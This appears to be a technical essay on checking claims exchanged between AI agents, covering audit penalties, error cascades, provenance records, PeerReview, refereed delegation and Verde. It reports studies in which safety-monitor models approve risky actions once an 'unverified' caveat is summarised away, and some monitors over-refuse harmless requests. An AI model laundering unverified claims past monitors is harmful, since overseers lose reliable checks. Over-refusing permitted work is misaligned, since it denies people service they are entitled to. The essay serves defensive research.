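If the receiver checks 20% of claims, the sender's loss if caught must be at least four times the gain from a false claim. A sender who could gain $120 from a fraudulent refund, for instance, must stand to lose at least $480. If the receiver checks only 5%, the loss must be at least 19 times the gain, or $2,280.

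The condition is stricter if the sender keeps its gain after being caught. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers a provider that is paid before any check. The expected penalty, *pL*, must then be at least the whole gain, *g*, which raises the $480 to $600. Weak checks require a much larger penalty. *Seal, Then Sample* gives a case in which an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of exposing one invalid part of a model's calculation. The penalty must exceed 53.7 times the gain if the auditor examines every job, and 537 times if it examines one in ten.

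Large penalties also hurt honest senders when a check goes wrong. If the receiver checks 20% of claims, wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones it checks and charges $480 each time, an honest sender loses 96 cents per claim on average. The penalty also deters only if someone can collect it, and a sender that can come back under a new name has little to lose. Xia and colleagues derive the condition for training companies but didn't test whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

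The threat of a penalty deters only a sender that knows its claim is false and weighs the gain against the risk. An agent that has misread a tool's output believes its claim, so it has no reason to withhold it. Penalties may persuade its operator to test the agent more carefully, but once the agent has made a mistake, only a check of that claim will find it. Checking 20% of claims therefore misses 80% of honest errors, however large the penalty.

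### How errors build up along a chain

When agents work in a chain, each one receives claims from the agent before it and bases its own claims on them. In Anand and Singh's model, each agent makes a new error with probability *g*, and a check at each handoff catches an inherited error with probability *c*. If a share *m* of the incoming results is false, the share of false results going out is

*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *c*)*m*

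If each agent makes new errors 5% of the time and nobody checks, 40% of results are false after ten agents, and the share keeps rising towards 100% as the chain grows. If a check at every handoff catches 90% of inherited errors, the share levels off at about 5.5%. These figures hold if errors are independent and one false input always makes the result false.

One final check that caught and corrected 90% of the errors would reduce the 40% to 4%, with far less work than checking at every handoff. Checking earlier is better only if errors become harder to catch or correct as they move along the chain.

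### The Hallucination Snowball

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested whether this happens, using a chain of four agents that answered questions about companies' financial filings. The first extracted figures, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed it for consistency. Each agent saw only the text from the one before it. After the first step, the researchers altered 346 figures across 140 questions, most by 15% to 40%.

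In one example, a false cost of $71.2 billion replaces the true cost of $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the third attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the fourth approves the reasoning.

Two checkers looked for the altered figures after each step. One was the model GPT-4o, which had no source documents and could only judge what seemed suspicious. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

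| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Written report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop came when figures turned into calculations. In the final report, neither checker could find 82 of the 346 altered figures (23.7%).

Singh and Pawar then ran the chain with three arrangements of a similar program:

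| Arrangement | Altered figures that survived | Reports free of them |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| A check at every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% |

According to the paper, the final check failed because the earlier steps had removed the information it needed. Once a percentage or a phrase such as "cost headwinds" has replaced a false cost figure, a checker has no amount to compare with the filing.

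However, this comparison exaggerates the effect. The final check could flag a false figure but not correct it, because no agent came after it, while the checks at the handoffs passed corrections on. The detection rates in the first table are better evidence that information is lost along the way. The loss is substantial, but the program could still find two thirds of the altered figures at the end. A final check that could send the report back for correction would probably do much better than 58.4%.

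The check at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the altered figures, the second check 51.7% and the third 10.7%. All three together caught only 76.9%, so the later checks mostly found figures that the first had already caught. If a receiver can run only one check in a chain like this, it should check the extracted figures before any agent calculates with them.

The checks at the handoffs added a total of about 0.9 seconds, and only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But the reports averaged 3.93 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 4.44 with a final check. In about a third of the interventions, the next agent dropped the false figure without using the correction, which left a gap in the report. The remedy is to replace the figure in the next agent's input instead of adding a note about it.

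By the same reasoning, the agent that first receives the claim "the mean refund was $84" should re-run the calculation before anyone builds on the result. That agent has the operation and can still get the payments file. If it writes "refunds are too high" and a third agent turns this into "the North shop has a quality problem", the agent that reads the last sentence may not know that there was a payments file.

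### How the verdict gets lost

An early check helps later agents only if they learn its verdict. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied what happens when a note keeps a claim but loses the warning that nobody has verified it. The experiment used 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data. One version of the note read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized", and the other read only "this action is authorized". A model acting as a safety monitor then approved or refused the action.

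| Monitor | Approval with the warning | Approval without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | nearly 100% |

Without the warning, these models approved the actions about as readily as when the note read "VERIFIED". The warning had no effect on some of the other models. Mistral-7B, for example, approved every risky action with or without it.

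Ordinary processing is enough to remove the warning. When five models summarised such notes, they lost the warning's meaning in 10% to 13% of cases. The loss ranged from 36% to 90% when five models compressed notes for an agent's memory. When Hu passed the notes through a summariser and a memory compressor before the monitor read them, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor.

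Keeping the word "unverified" in the text only partly solves the problem. A better summariser kept the wording in 98% of notes instead of 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summariser tended to state the authorisation first and put the caveat at the end, where it had less effect. Instructing monitors to reject unverified claims worked for two Qwen models, but it made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many legitimate requests. The warning also made some monitors too cautious in general. With it, Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 harmless requests in the test.

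Delegation can cause a similar loss. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found that a weaker agent reported a record's missing provenance in only 96 of 180 runs, while the main agent noticed it in all 180 when it read the record itself.

### Keeping a claim and its status together

A more reliable approach is to give each claim a record of where it came from and what supports it. Cao and Dou (2026) tested this in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Five agents in a row each wrote a short summary for the next. They received only text in one version, while in the other they also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return these in separate fields.

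| After five agents | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with the same meaning, one model throughout | 62.67% | 96.95% |
| Claims with the same meaning, five different models | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Share of unsupported details, one model throughout | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Share of unsupported details, five different models | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The record doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. It kept these unsupported claims almost unchanged, which is useful only if a later agent reads the status field. The study also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the record and how much came from putting the claim in a separate field, which makes the claim easier to copy.

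The agents also didn't always preserve the record. In the chain of different models, the fourth agent returned it complete in only 64.6% of cases and the fifth in 99.93%. Cao and Dou compared each agent's output with what that agent had received, not with the original record, so the fifth agent's higher figure doesn't mean that the lost information came back.

Structured fields can get lost too if a language model rewrites them. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-7B preserved a warning in a separate field in at least 85% of summaries, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 10%. With ordinary sentences the order reversed: Llama preserved the warning every time and Qwen in at most 25%. Ordinary code should therefore copy the fields from one message to the next. The model can write whatever text it likes around them, but it shouldn't be able to change them. For the refund claim, the fields could be:

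```
claim:      mean refund, North shop, March 2026: 84.00 US dollars
verdict:    confirmed
scope:      calculation re-run; amounts not checked with the bank
checked:    3 April 2026, by agent B
rests on:   payments_q1.csv, SHA-256 digest 7c1e...; mean, version 2.1
```

The scope field is needed because a structured field can itself hide doubt about whether its value is correct, as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) warns. The software that carries out an action should read the verdict directly instead of a model's summary. The same applies to the "accept-unproven" verdict of Proof-Carrying Messages, because a later agent that sees only "accept" will trust the claim too much.

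### Rechecking when a premise falls

The last field in the record is useful when an input turns out to be wrong. Suppose the bank reports on 5 April that refund 5 was $50, not $150. Its message mentions only that refund, but the mean, the decision to pause refunds and the report about the North shop all depend on the amount.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, built a memory system called Tether for this problem. It works in three steps:

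1. When an agent records that something passed a check, it also records the exact versions of everything the result depends on.
2. Before another task uses the result, ordinary software follows these links back through any number of steps.
3. If anything along the way has failed or has a newer version, the software marks the result as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

In simulated histories, agents published items such as software packages, and something an item depended on, such as a signing key, later failed. An agent with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the items that this made invalid. An agent using Tether published 0.3% of them and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding all saved verdicts after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

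The method depends on complete links. When users mentioned the dependencies in a different conversation from the check, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the invalid items. A receiver that re-runs a claim can record the links more easily, because the message already names the file and the operation, and the receiver only has to save them with the verdict.

The idea is older than language models. *PACMI* (2026) notes that in 1979 Doyle described programs that recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons no longer held.

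A withdrawn verdict should become "undecided", not "contradicted", because the conclusion may still be right for another reason. Language models often miss this distinction. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten models to choose a candidate who had priority, then withdrew the priority and asked again. The models were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate now had the best claim, but only 46.7% when the original candidate was still the right choice because they had the highest score. Letting the models reason first raised the second figure to 74.5%.

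The receiver should therefore re-run the dependent operations instead of asking a model whether its conclusion still holds. If the bank had corrected refund 5 to $140, the mean would be $82 and refunds should stay paused, even though the original figure of $84 was wrong. The bank actually corrected it to $50, so refunds should resume.

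## Settling a disagreement over a re-run

Suppose the sender reports a mean refund of $84.00, but the receiver re-runs the operation and gets $95.00. The sender may have made a mistake or lied, or both agents may have calculated correctly but used different files or software versions. The receiver should find out why the figures differ before it rejects the claim.

### Finding the cause

The receiver can test the possible causes in this order, starting with the cheapest to rule out:

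| Possible cause | Test | What to do if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong snapshot | Compare the digests of the two files | Get the sender's file and re-run the operation on it |
| Different software | Compare versions, parameters and settings | Re-run with the sender's version |
| Tolerance too tight | Repeat the operation several times and measure how far honest results differ | Answer "undecided" and set a wider tolerance for later claims |
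| Faulty checker | Run the checker on a case with a known answer, or ask someone else to re-run the operation with separately written code | Repair the checker and repeat the check |
| False claim | Rule out the other four | Answer "contradicted" |

In the example the digests match, so both agents used the same file. But the sender used version 2.1 of the operation and the receiver used version 2.2, which leaves out partial refunds. The $40 refund was partial, so the receiver averaged only the other four and got $95. When the receiver re-runs version 2.1, it gets $84.00 and confirms the claim. Someone still has to decide which version fits the shop's policy.

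To set the tolerance fairly, the receiver should measure the spread of its own runs without looking at the sender's figure. Sums in whole cents don't vary between runs, so even a one-cent difference must have another cause.

Faults in the checker are easy to overlook. In Lei and Lei's study of announced repairs, the fix existed in all four cases where the check had failed. Haeberlen and colleagues had a similar experience with their system PeerReview, which checks computers by re-running their logs. Some of the mismatches it found came from timing bugs in an email program, which typically appeared in the original run or the re-run but not both.

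Even if the receiver has ruled out every innocent cause of the disagreement, other agents have only its word for this. They can't tell whether the sender made a false claim or the receiver made a false accusation, so the receiver needs evidence they can check themselves.

### How PeerReview produces proof

PeerReview dates from 2007 and was built for ordinary programs. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate it with networked computers (nodes) that lend each other a resource such as storage. Each node has 10 units. When a client asks a node for some, the node must grant the request if it has enough left. Otherwise the request waits until another client releases its units.

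Suppose server B grants 5 units to client A and then, before A releases them, 8 units to client C. B has now lent 13 units out of 10. Neither client can detect this alone, because a server with 10 units may properly grant 5 or 8. PeerReview exposes B as follows:

1. Every node logs the messages it sends and receives. The log is a hash chain, so the digest of each entry depends on all the entries before it.
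2. Each message carries the sending node's latest digest, signed. The receiving node returns its own signed digest with an acknowledgement. B therefore commits itself to one version of its history every time it grants a request.
3. A and C pass B's signed digests to B's witnesses, which are other nodes with the job of checking B.
4. A witness asks B for the log entries that connect these digests. If B kept one log for A and another for C, no single chain contains both digests, and B's own signatures prove that it tampered with its log.
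5. If B hands over a single log, the witness starts a reference implementation, which is a trusted copy of the program that B should be running, and feeds it the recorded requests. After granting 5 units, the copy has 5 left and makes the request for 8 wait. B's log shows a grant instead, which proves that B broke the rules.

The witness can pass the signed digest and the relevant part of the log to any other node, which can repeat the check instead of trusting the witness.

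B can also refuse to answer. Other nodes can't distinguish a refusal from a slow connection, so PeerReview reports B as "suspected" until B answers, and other nodes can stop dealing with B in the meantime. It reports B as "exposed" only when it has proof, and B can't undo this by answering later. In the terms used here, "suspected" corresponds to "undecided" and "exposed" to "contradicted".

In one test, three nodes of a shared email system falsely replied that a stored item didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, even though the node that had stored the item and the node that asked for it were never online at the same time.

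### Guarantees, assumptions and costs

PeerReview guarantees that if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually expose or permanently suspect the offender or one of its accomplices. It also guarantees that correct nodes never expose each other and that any suspicion between them eventually ends. If two faulty nodes break the rules only in their dealings with each other and hide the evidence, the other nodes may never detect this.

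These guarantees rest on six assumptions:

- A correct node is deterministic.
- Messages between correct nodes eventually arrive.
- Nobody can find two different inputs with the same digest.
- Each node has a single identity tied to its key, and nobody can forge its signature.
- Witnesses have a reference implementation.
- Either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

If the last assumption fails, PeerReview may miss faults, but it still doesn't accuse correct nodes.

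| Cost | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Delay | About 1.5 milliseconds per request, mostly for signatures |
| Computing | With two witnesses per node, file servers handled about a third as many requests, because each also re-ran the requests of two others |
| Network traffic | From 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second for each email node with five witnesses |
| Storage | 14.4 MB of log per email node per hour |

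The amount of traffic also limits the size of the network. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email system could grow to about 130 nodes on home connections if a tenth of the nodes were faulty, or to more than 10,000 if its users accepted a tiny chance of missing a fault. Signatures are much faster to compute and network capacity is much less expensive now than in 2007, but a witness that re-runs everything still has to repeat all the work.

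### What a language model changes

An agent driven by a language model breaks two of the assumptions. Such agents aren't deterministic and have no reference implementation, as Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita*. No program defines the one correct reply to a customer's email, so a witness has nothing to compare the agent's reply with.

Recording the model's outputs restores part of the check. PeerReview already stores the seed for random numbers and logs the time of each event. A witness can likewise treat each model reply as a recorded input. It plays back the recorded replies, replays the agent's ordinary code on them, and checks that the code makes the same tool calls and sends the same messages. If the model's reply specified a $120 refund and the agent's software requested $1,200, the re-run exposes the change.

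*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues) made such recording automatic for unmodified programs. The software logs every unpredictable event while the program runs. Haeberlen and colleagues report that it can detect all 26 cheats they downloaded for the online game Counterstrike. Recording lowered the game's frame rate by 14% and produced about 148 MB of log per hour. The checker doesn't have to trust the recording software, because if a player's computer sends a message that the genuine game could never have sent, no recording can make the re-run match.

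This argument doesn't hold for a model's replies. A model can produce almost any text, so a reply the operator invented will re-run without a mismatch. The agent's harness may also leave replies out of the record, as SWE-agent does. To check the replies, the witness needs either a signature from the company that runs the model or one of the methods for re-running a model's output.

The strength of the evidence depends on who runs the model. Du and Chen get exact re-runs when they fix the model's weights, software and seeds, and process one run at a time on an otherwise idle server. For a model that another company hosts, they repeat the run many times and report a confidence interval.

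### Refereed delegation

Refereed delegation has several parties run the same program and compares their results, whereas PeerReview compares a node with a reference copy. In *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a client that hands a calculation to two or more servers. The client is sure to get the correct answer as long as one server is honest, even if it doesn't know which.

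If all the servers return the same answer, the client accepts it. If they disagree, a referee, which may be the client, looks for the point where the runs diverge, because the client probably lacked the capacity to run the whole program itself when it delegated the work. The two runs began in the same state and ended in different ones, so there must be a step that both began in the same state and finished in different states.

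Suppose the program has 1,024 steps and the runs first differ at step 700. The referee asks both servers for a digest of their state after step 512. If the digests match, it searches the later half, and if they differ, it searches the earlier half. Each question halves the range:

| Question | Compare the states after step | Digests | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Match | 513 to 1,024 |
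| 2 | 768 | Differ | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Match | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Match | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Match | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Match | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | Differ | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Match | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Match | 700 |

The referee then obtains the state after step 699, checks it against the digest that both servers gave, and runs step 700 itself. A server whose digest for step 700 doesn't match the result is wrong. The referee has run one step instead of 1,024, and it would need only 20 questions for a program with a million steps.

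*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a working version for Windows programs, tested on live cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of the 2013 paper's protocols is now in commercial use.

Two honest agents can use the same idea to find the cause of a mismatch. If they disagree about the mean refund, they could compare their results after loading the file, after selecting the March refunds and after taking the mean. If the files match but one agent has selected five refunds and the other four, the mismatch comes from the selection, perhaps because they used different time zones.

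### Verde

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. The state of a large network fills many gigabytes, and even one training step may be too much work for the referee, so Verde narrows the dispute in two stages.

Verde first finds the training step where the two providers diverge. Digests are so short that the providers can send up to about 100 at once, so Verde splits the range into many parts each round instead of halving it. With 32 digests per round, two rounds would be enough for 1,024 steps. After each round, the providers repeat only the disputed stretch of training and save more states within it. With 20 saved states per round, this adds less than 6% to the original work.

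The second stage finds the operator, which is a single calculation within the step, such as multiplying two matrices. Each provider lists the operators with digests of their inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs and then proceeds according to the difference:

| What differs | What the referee does |
|---|---|
| The operator or its connections to others | Compares both versions with the model that the client specified |
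| An input | Asks for proof that it came from the agreed starting state or from an earlier operator |
| The output | Re-runs this operator |

Verde's referee calculates only if the outputs differ, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the referee must still hold the whole program and be able to multiply large matrices. This makes Verde a poor fit for programs that run on a blockchain, but many receiving agents could meet these requirements.

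Verde fails if every provider is dishonest. Providers that collude can return the same false result, so no dispute arises. If they return different false results, the referee rejects all but one and accepts the one that remains.

### Reproducible operators and their cost

Comparing digests works only if honest providers get exactly the same numbers. Different GPUs may add numbers in a different order, so two honest providers could get different rounding and end up in a dispute. Arun and colleagues prevent this with RepOps, a library of operators that fixes the order. In matrix multiplication, the GPU still calculates many entries of the result at once, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another.

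This leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused. The table shows how much longer the models took with RepOps than with standard routines:

| Model and GPU | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama 1B, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama 1B, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 8B, A100 with more memory | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Two providers running Llama 8B with RepOps together use about four times as much GPU time as one provider using standard routines. By comparison, Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. The tested version of RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU for each provider. The paper reports measurements for the operators but not for how long a complete dispute takes.

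Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, avoid most of the slowdown by allowing small differences. They measured how much each operator's output varied across four types of GPU and set tolerances at three times the largest variation. Normal runs took 0.3% longer, and 1,000 honest runs led to no disputes. When a dispute arose, finding the disputed operator took 11 to 13 halvings. The challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of running the model once.

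At the last step, a referee can reject an output that exceeds the mathematical limits on rounding error, but these limits are loose. The researchers altered the next token of Qwen3-8B in up to 2.4% of attempts with changes that stayed within the limits. The measured tolerances stopped every attempt, but applying them requires a vote by a committee with an honest majority.

### Comparison with majority voting

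Having several agents re-run the operation and accepting the most common answer is simpler than using a referee, but less reliable if the referee can settle every dispute. Suppose three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote can fail only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens in 2.8% of cases. With the referee, one correct agent is enough, so the check fails only when all three are wrong, in 0.1% of cases.

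The difference between voting and using a referee is larger if the checkers share an error or collude. Two checkers with the same bug or the same dishonest operator will outvote a single correct one every time, and an operator can gain votes by registering more agents. A referee would still decide for the correct checker, because re-running the disputed step shows which checker departed from the agreed program. But if the agreed program is wrong, or all the checkers read the same false data, neither voting nor a referee helps.

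| | PeerReview | Refereed delegation | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | The node or one of its witnesses | One of the parties that run the program | More than half of the checkers |
| What it requires | A deterministic program, a reference copy and signed logs | Identical results from honest parties, and a referee | Answers that can be compared |
| What it produces | Proof against a faulty node | The correct result, and proof against the other parties | The most common answer |

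*Game of Coding* (2026) notes that voting needs an honest majority, while a dispute needs only one honest challenger. It names two drawbacks of disputes. Systems often leave several days for someone to object, and the method fails if honest results differ slightly. RepOps and TAO address the second problem.

Voting is still useful for questions of judgement, which a referee can't settle by re-running one step. For example, three models from different families can vote on whether a contract is high risk.

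### While the dispute is open

The receiver may have to act before anyone has settled the dispute. If both results lead to the same decision, as $84 and $95 do, it can act at once. If they are $84 and $67.50, the right decision depends on which is correct. The shop can pay a refund later but may not be able to recover one it has already paid, so the receiver should hold new refunds for now.

An agent should withhold any irreversible action that depends on a disputed claim. PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected someone, and Haeberlen and colleagues warn that this isn't enough when the harm is permanent, such as when a cash machine pays out money. Software that can hold an action needn't slow ordinary work. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

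A dishonest agent could start disputes just to block others. TAO discourages this by taking a deposit from each side, and the loser forfeits its deposit. It also sets a time limit for each round, and a party that misses it loses the round. Between agents, if one misses a deadline, the result should only be "undecided", because an honest agent may have lost its connection.

A database may delete old versions of its data within days, so both agents should immediately save the signed claim, the snapshot, both results, the software versions and settings, the comparison rule and any recorded model replies. Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping logs for months. If a record has disappeared, Du and Chen's method identifies whose message is missing and widens the range of possible responsibility, so an agent can't prove its innocence by destroying evidence.

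If the agents can't settle the dispute themselves, a person should decide. That person needs to know where the two runs first differ, which causes remain possible, and what problems a delay would cause.

A language model can help prepare this summary but shouldn't assign blame. Du and Chen gave model judges simulated accidents that no agent had caused. The judges blamed someone in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The study's main model, Qwen2.5-72B, is from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Models also overrate the evidence in an agent's records. Dai and colleagues found that models overstated the share of evidence that was independent of the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends that ordinary software produce the records and re-runs, while the model only sorts cases, reconstructs timelines and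 drafts findings.

More than one agent may be at fault. Du and Chen examined 145 failures in groups of agents that solved maths problems. In 138 of them, responsibility lay with both an agent that made an error and the agent whose duty was to combine the answers correctly. When the researchers changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases. The people who set up a group of agents should therefore write down, before a dispute arises, which agent must check which claims.
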